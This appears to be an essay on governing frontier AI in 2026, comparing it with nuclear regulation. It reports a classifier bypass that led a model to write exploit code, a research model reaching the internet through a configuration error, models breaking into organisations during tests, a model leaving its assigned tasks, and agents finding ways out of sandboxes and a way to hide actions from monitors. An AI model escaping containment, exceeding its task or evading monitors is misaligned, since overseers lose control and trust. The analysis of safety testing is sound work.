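Anthropic had released one model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests useful for an attack. Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards, and Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary and other officials about this. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, citing national security. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent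 the letter.

The letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both versions. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or remove the model, and that "Dario refused", but a source familiar with Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to comply and no earlier warning. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new models. It later reported that eight other models, including one of its own smaller ones, could produce the same code. Outsiders cannot easily judge who was right, because Anthropic ran those tests itself and the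 letter did not explain the government's concern in detail.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW.

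The episode shows that officials can withdraw a model far faster than they ever closed a reactor, and without a disaster. Their tools fit the job poorly, though, since an order about foreigners also cut off Americans' access to the model. When Frances Kelsey delayed approval of thalidomide, the law specified what kind of evidence she should demand, but here nobody had agreed on how serious a bypass must be to justify a recall. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that would score a bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easy it is to find.

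### Projects that take months

A reactor took ten years or more to plan and build, so rules written after Three Mile Island applied to dozens of unfinished plants. An AI training run takes months, so most new rules would arrive after the model that prompted them was finished, though they would affect the next one.

Short projects also make pauses cheaper. Suppose a developer's chips lose their value evenly over five years:

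11 idle days ÷ 1,826 days ≈ 0.6 percent of the chips' value

2 idle years ÷ 5 years = 40 percent

OpenAI paused training for eleven days in September, while the Peach Bottom nuclear plant stood idle for roughly two years. A pause in training also costs less than its length suggests, because the company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions, whereas a utility could earn nothing from a half-built reactor. An AI company can therefore stop training for two weeks with little loss, but a long halt to all its work would destroy its investment faster than high interest rates hurt the utilities.

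| | American reactors around 1979 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Dozens of utilities, rarely competing for customers | Five American developers in the White House accord, at least seven Chinese developers by CNAS's count |
| Length of a project | Ten years or more | Months |
| Income during a halt | None from an unfinished plant | Sales of existing models continue |
| Substitutes | Coal, oil and gas | A rival's model, an older model, or people |
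| Withdrawal | Possible, one plant at a time | Immediate for models on the developer's computers, impossible for downloaded copies |

A government gives up less by restricting a technology when people have substitutes. Customers who lost Fable 5 could still use Anthropic's other models or a competitor's, so removing it did the country little harm. Removing every advanced model would be much harder. Italy could close its reactors after Chernobyl because it barely used them. Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* notes that AI infrastructure is already so embedded in the economy that serious restrictions could disrupt it. If that dependence grows, an accident in five years may provoke a weaker response than the same accident now.

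The last row of the table has no close parallel in the earlier cases. Grünenthal could stop selling thalidomide, and the remaining tablets would run out within a few years. But anyone can download an open-weight model and copy it indefinitely, so a government could punish the company that released it without removing the danger.

A government could still restrict the next model. Large data centres are few, expensive and easy to find. They need as much electricity as a city, and most of their advanced chips come from one company, Nvidia. Inspectors would probably have fewer sites to visit than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does, although they could not tell from outside what the computers were doing.

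This control weakens as computing gets cheaper. In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ calculations to train and cost more than $100 million. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 article in the Washington University Law Review, cites a projection by CNAS that training a model of that size would cost $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. If the cost falls by the same percentage each year:

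$155 million × (31 ÷ 155)^(2/5) ≈ $81 million in 2026

A model large enough to be covered by California's bill in 2024 would have fallen outside it two years later, because training it would have cost less. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so nobody tested the threshold. Monitoring the largest data centres would slow the development of the most capable new models, but smaller companies would still soon be able to build models with today's dangerous abilities.

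### Companies pause after July

Joseph Rees argued that utilities policed one another because an accident at one threatened them all. If AI companies are in the same position, the attack on Hugging Face should have changed how OpenAI's competitors behaved too.

OpenAI changed first, pausing some frontier training in August and moving resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Later that month, according to Reuters, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its assigned tasks in internal tests.

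Anthropic said in late August that it had suspended outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and, for several weeks, its riskier training exercises. This looks like the shared fear that Rees described, but Anthropic had its own reason, having admitted a month earlier that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

The clearest sign of a shared reputation came on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Only the promise about evaluators committed anyone to a specific action. Adevărul's *Cum se pregătesc Anthropic,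 OpenAI și alte companii pentru posibile consecințe catastrofale* notes that the leaders of all three companies agree on the need to slow down but have not said what they will do about it.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. According to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat, he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. His view is a serious alternative to Amodei's, since a careful company can protect its customers without waiting for careless ones. But acting alone does not protect a company against a careless competitor, which is the protection the utilities had wanted from INPO.

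Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for OpenAI's troubles or its own. By November the company had sold shares to the public at a valuation above $2 trillion, according to Channel 4 News. It had told investors that more powerful AI might create existential risks for humanity, and Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, writes that its new shareholders cannot say Amodei did not warn them. A utility in 1980 would have struggled to sell shares for a reactor with a warning like that. An accident that kills people may make each AI company's prospects depend on the others' safety, but the July attack has done so only modestly.

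### How close the companies are to having an INPO

OpenAI's pause in training in September shows what an inspector would add. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it found no way out that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the company's monitors.

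OpenAI carried out the tests, judged the results and decided when to start again. The flu researchers also chose when to end their pause, but Philadelphia Electric could not restart Peach Bottom without the NRC's permission. In October METR and Redwood reported that a separate pilot review had found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired everything that affected the safeguards on its products. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). At a nuclear plant, INPO's next team of inspectors would have checked such repairs.

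| What helped INPO work | Frontier AI companies in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Few members | Present among American developers, but Chinese companies and users of downloaded models are outside the group |
| Each member can lose heavily from another's accident | Weak so far |
| Little competition, so members can show each other how they work | Absent |
| Engineers from one company can judge another's plant | Partly present, since outside evaluators have found real weaknesses |
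| An insurer that charges careless members more | Absent |
| A regulator that can shut down a careless member | Partly present, as the order against Fable 5 showed, but improvised |

Competition is the biggest obstacle. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn things worth billions of dollars. Independent evaluators avoid this problem, but they have fewer people and less experience running such systems than the companies. Adevărul also quotes a former OpenAI safety employee who said the main problem is the lack of a safety culture like those in aviation and nuclear power. The nuclear industry had to build much of its safety culture after 1979, so the lack of one in AI is mainly a reason to start early.

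The nearest attempt at an INPO is the White House accord of 29 September, which Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 3 December the companies accepted dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the main ones:

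- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for introducing internal controls
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum standards for those controls, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance

One purpose of the controls is to keep models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly, as they did in July. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, according to TNOnline's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026).

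The accord goes further than the chemical industry's Responsible Care did at first, because it requires outside auditors. But each company will hire its own, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. INPO's inspectors answered to an organisation that served all the utilities and also reported to their insurer. Critics of S.B. 1047 had a similar worry about relying on companies to assess their own risks. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites Facebook's assurances about privacy before the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on 87 million users. The accord could become a real inspectorate if the Forum chose the auditors and gave every member's board the results, but the December announcement doesn't commit the companies to that.

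### What governments stand to lose

On the day he signed the accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). An executive order that day replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, 2026, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*).

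The same administration had withdrawn Fable 5 in June. The two decisions are consistent if officials mainly want the United States to have the most capable models and to keep them out of foreign hands. Both decisions keep the government close to the companies, which carries a risk that Japan also faced before Fukushima, when the same ministry promoted and regulated nuclear power.

The European Union has fewer leading developers to protect and more power to act. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, order a company to withdraw one, and fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. These powers come from a law the EU adopted in 2024, before any of this year's incidents. The EU has also shown that it worries about falling behind. A revision of the law that took effect on 27 July postponed the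 duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Legislators had agreed on the delay before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the attack, so it does not show that they dismissed the attack.

American states have acted without waiting for the federal government. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. The penalties are tiny for companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but the reporting rules could matter more, since the Medicare incident took 14 weeks to become public. The state laws also give Congress a text to copy quickly, as the FDA's already drafted bill did in 1962.

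AI companies expect such a hurry. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were rehearsing for the backlash after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders expected one within six to 12 months. OpenAI said that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. Much of the planning consists of educating members of Congress, because the executives think regulation cannot pass now but want to shape whatever passes afterwards. The industry is putting Kingdon's theory into practice. Proposals already in circulation range from a ban on superintelligence to a compulsory kill switch, which has support in both parties and from some companies.

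### Who would gain if AI slowed down

Nobody sells an alternative to AI as a whole, the way coal and oil companies sold alternatives to nuclear power. The closest match to the miners' unions would be unions in jobs that AI threatens, and sympathetic politicians would speak for them. Chip makers, builders and power companies whose income now depends on new data centres would oppose them.

Slowing one developer is different, because its competitors sell the substitute. Amazon, whose report led to the suspension of Fable 5, competes with Anthropic. But it is also Anthropic's largest investor, with $13 billion committed, and sells it computing power, so it would have lost heavily if the suspension had lasted. Its motives are uncertain, because it is unclear whether it tested the model on its own initiative or at the government's request. The case still shows that a competitor can find a fault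 and report it directly to the government, which the owners of Peach Bottom never had to fear from another utility.

Rules can also favour large companies over small ones, as drug regulation did after 1962. Critics of S.B. 1047 said that start-ups, unlike established companies, could not absorb the cost of compliance, and more than 140 machine-learning start-ups signed a letter against the bill. Large companies did not simply welcome it either. After technology firms and trade associations objected, legislators dropped a clause that would have covered cheaper models as capable as the largest ones. This weakened the bill but also meant that it would have covered fewer small developers. After a disaster, the largest AI companies would probably oppose a halt but accept rules that their smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

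### If an enemy used AI

Curi, citing the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports that a Chinese hacker recently attacked South Korean financial companies, including two banks, and stole the data of tens of thousands of customers. He allegedly used Chinese models, including DeepSeek, and asked Anthropic's Claude Code where he could sell the data. Digital Trends wrongly attributed the attack to "rogue AI agents". The mistake matters for policy because controlling developers is the remedy for agents that act on their own, but when a criminal uses a downloaded model, governments have to look for better defences.

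Most cybersecurity specialists think only AI can defend against AI attacks, according to Curi. That makes AI similar to anthrax research, which the US government restricted after 2001 while spending far more on it. The Fable 5 episode followed the same pattern on a small scale. The government excluded foreigners, as the PATRIOT Act had excluded visitors from certain countries from work on listed pathogens. American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, on 26 June, and the government obtained earlier access to new models and a share of Anthropic's computing power. An attack by a foreign enemy would probably accelerate all of this, slowing AI for the public and foreign customers while the armed forces and intelligence agencies used more of it.

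### Would China cancel any brake?

CNAS warns that a disaster could lead the United States to slow down while its competitors continued. Others conclude that no American government would slow down, whatever happened. Hinton does not accept that the West must keep building more powerful AI because China might otherwise overtake it, according to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg.

The history of nuclear power partly supports him. Rivalry with the Soviet Union did not keep American utilities ordering reactors in the late 1970s or stop the NRC from making them more expensive after Three Mile Island. The United States then lost much of the export market to Russia and China. Washington let this happen because few people thought falling behind in power stations would lead to defeat in a war.

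Nuclear weapons are the harder comparison. The superpowers kept building nuclear submarines after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and AI does not divide neatly into civilian and military versions. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Any government that thinks such models will decide the next war will treat them more like warheads than power stations.

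Even nuclear rivals sometimes accepted a common limit. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test dropped fallout on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Public alarm about fallout grew, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from far away, so neither had to trust the other. They went on testing underground, and France and China refused to sign. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not end the arms race.

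A similar bargain over AI would target a danger that both countries fear, such as agents escaping from tests, and leave the competition for better models alone. Compliance would be harder to check, because a training run that breaks the rules looks the same from outside as one that keeps them. In September the United States and China took a smaller step. After Trump met Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios and Reuters. Like the notification convention of 1986, the channel is for governments to warn each other after something has gone wrong, and it does not require either country to slow AI development.
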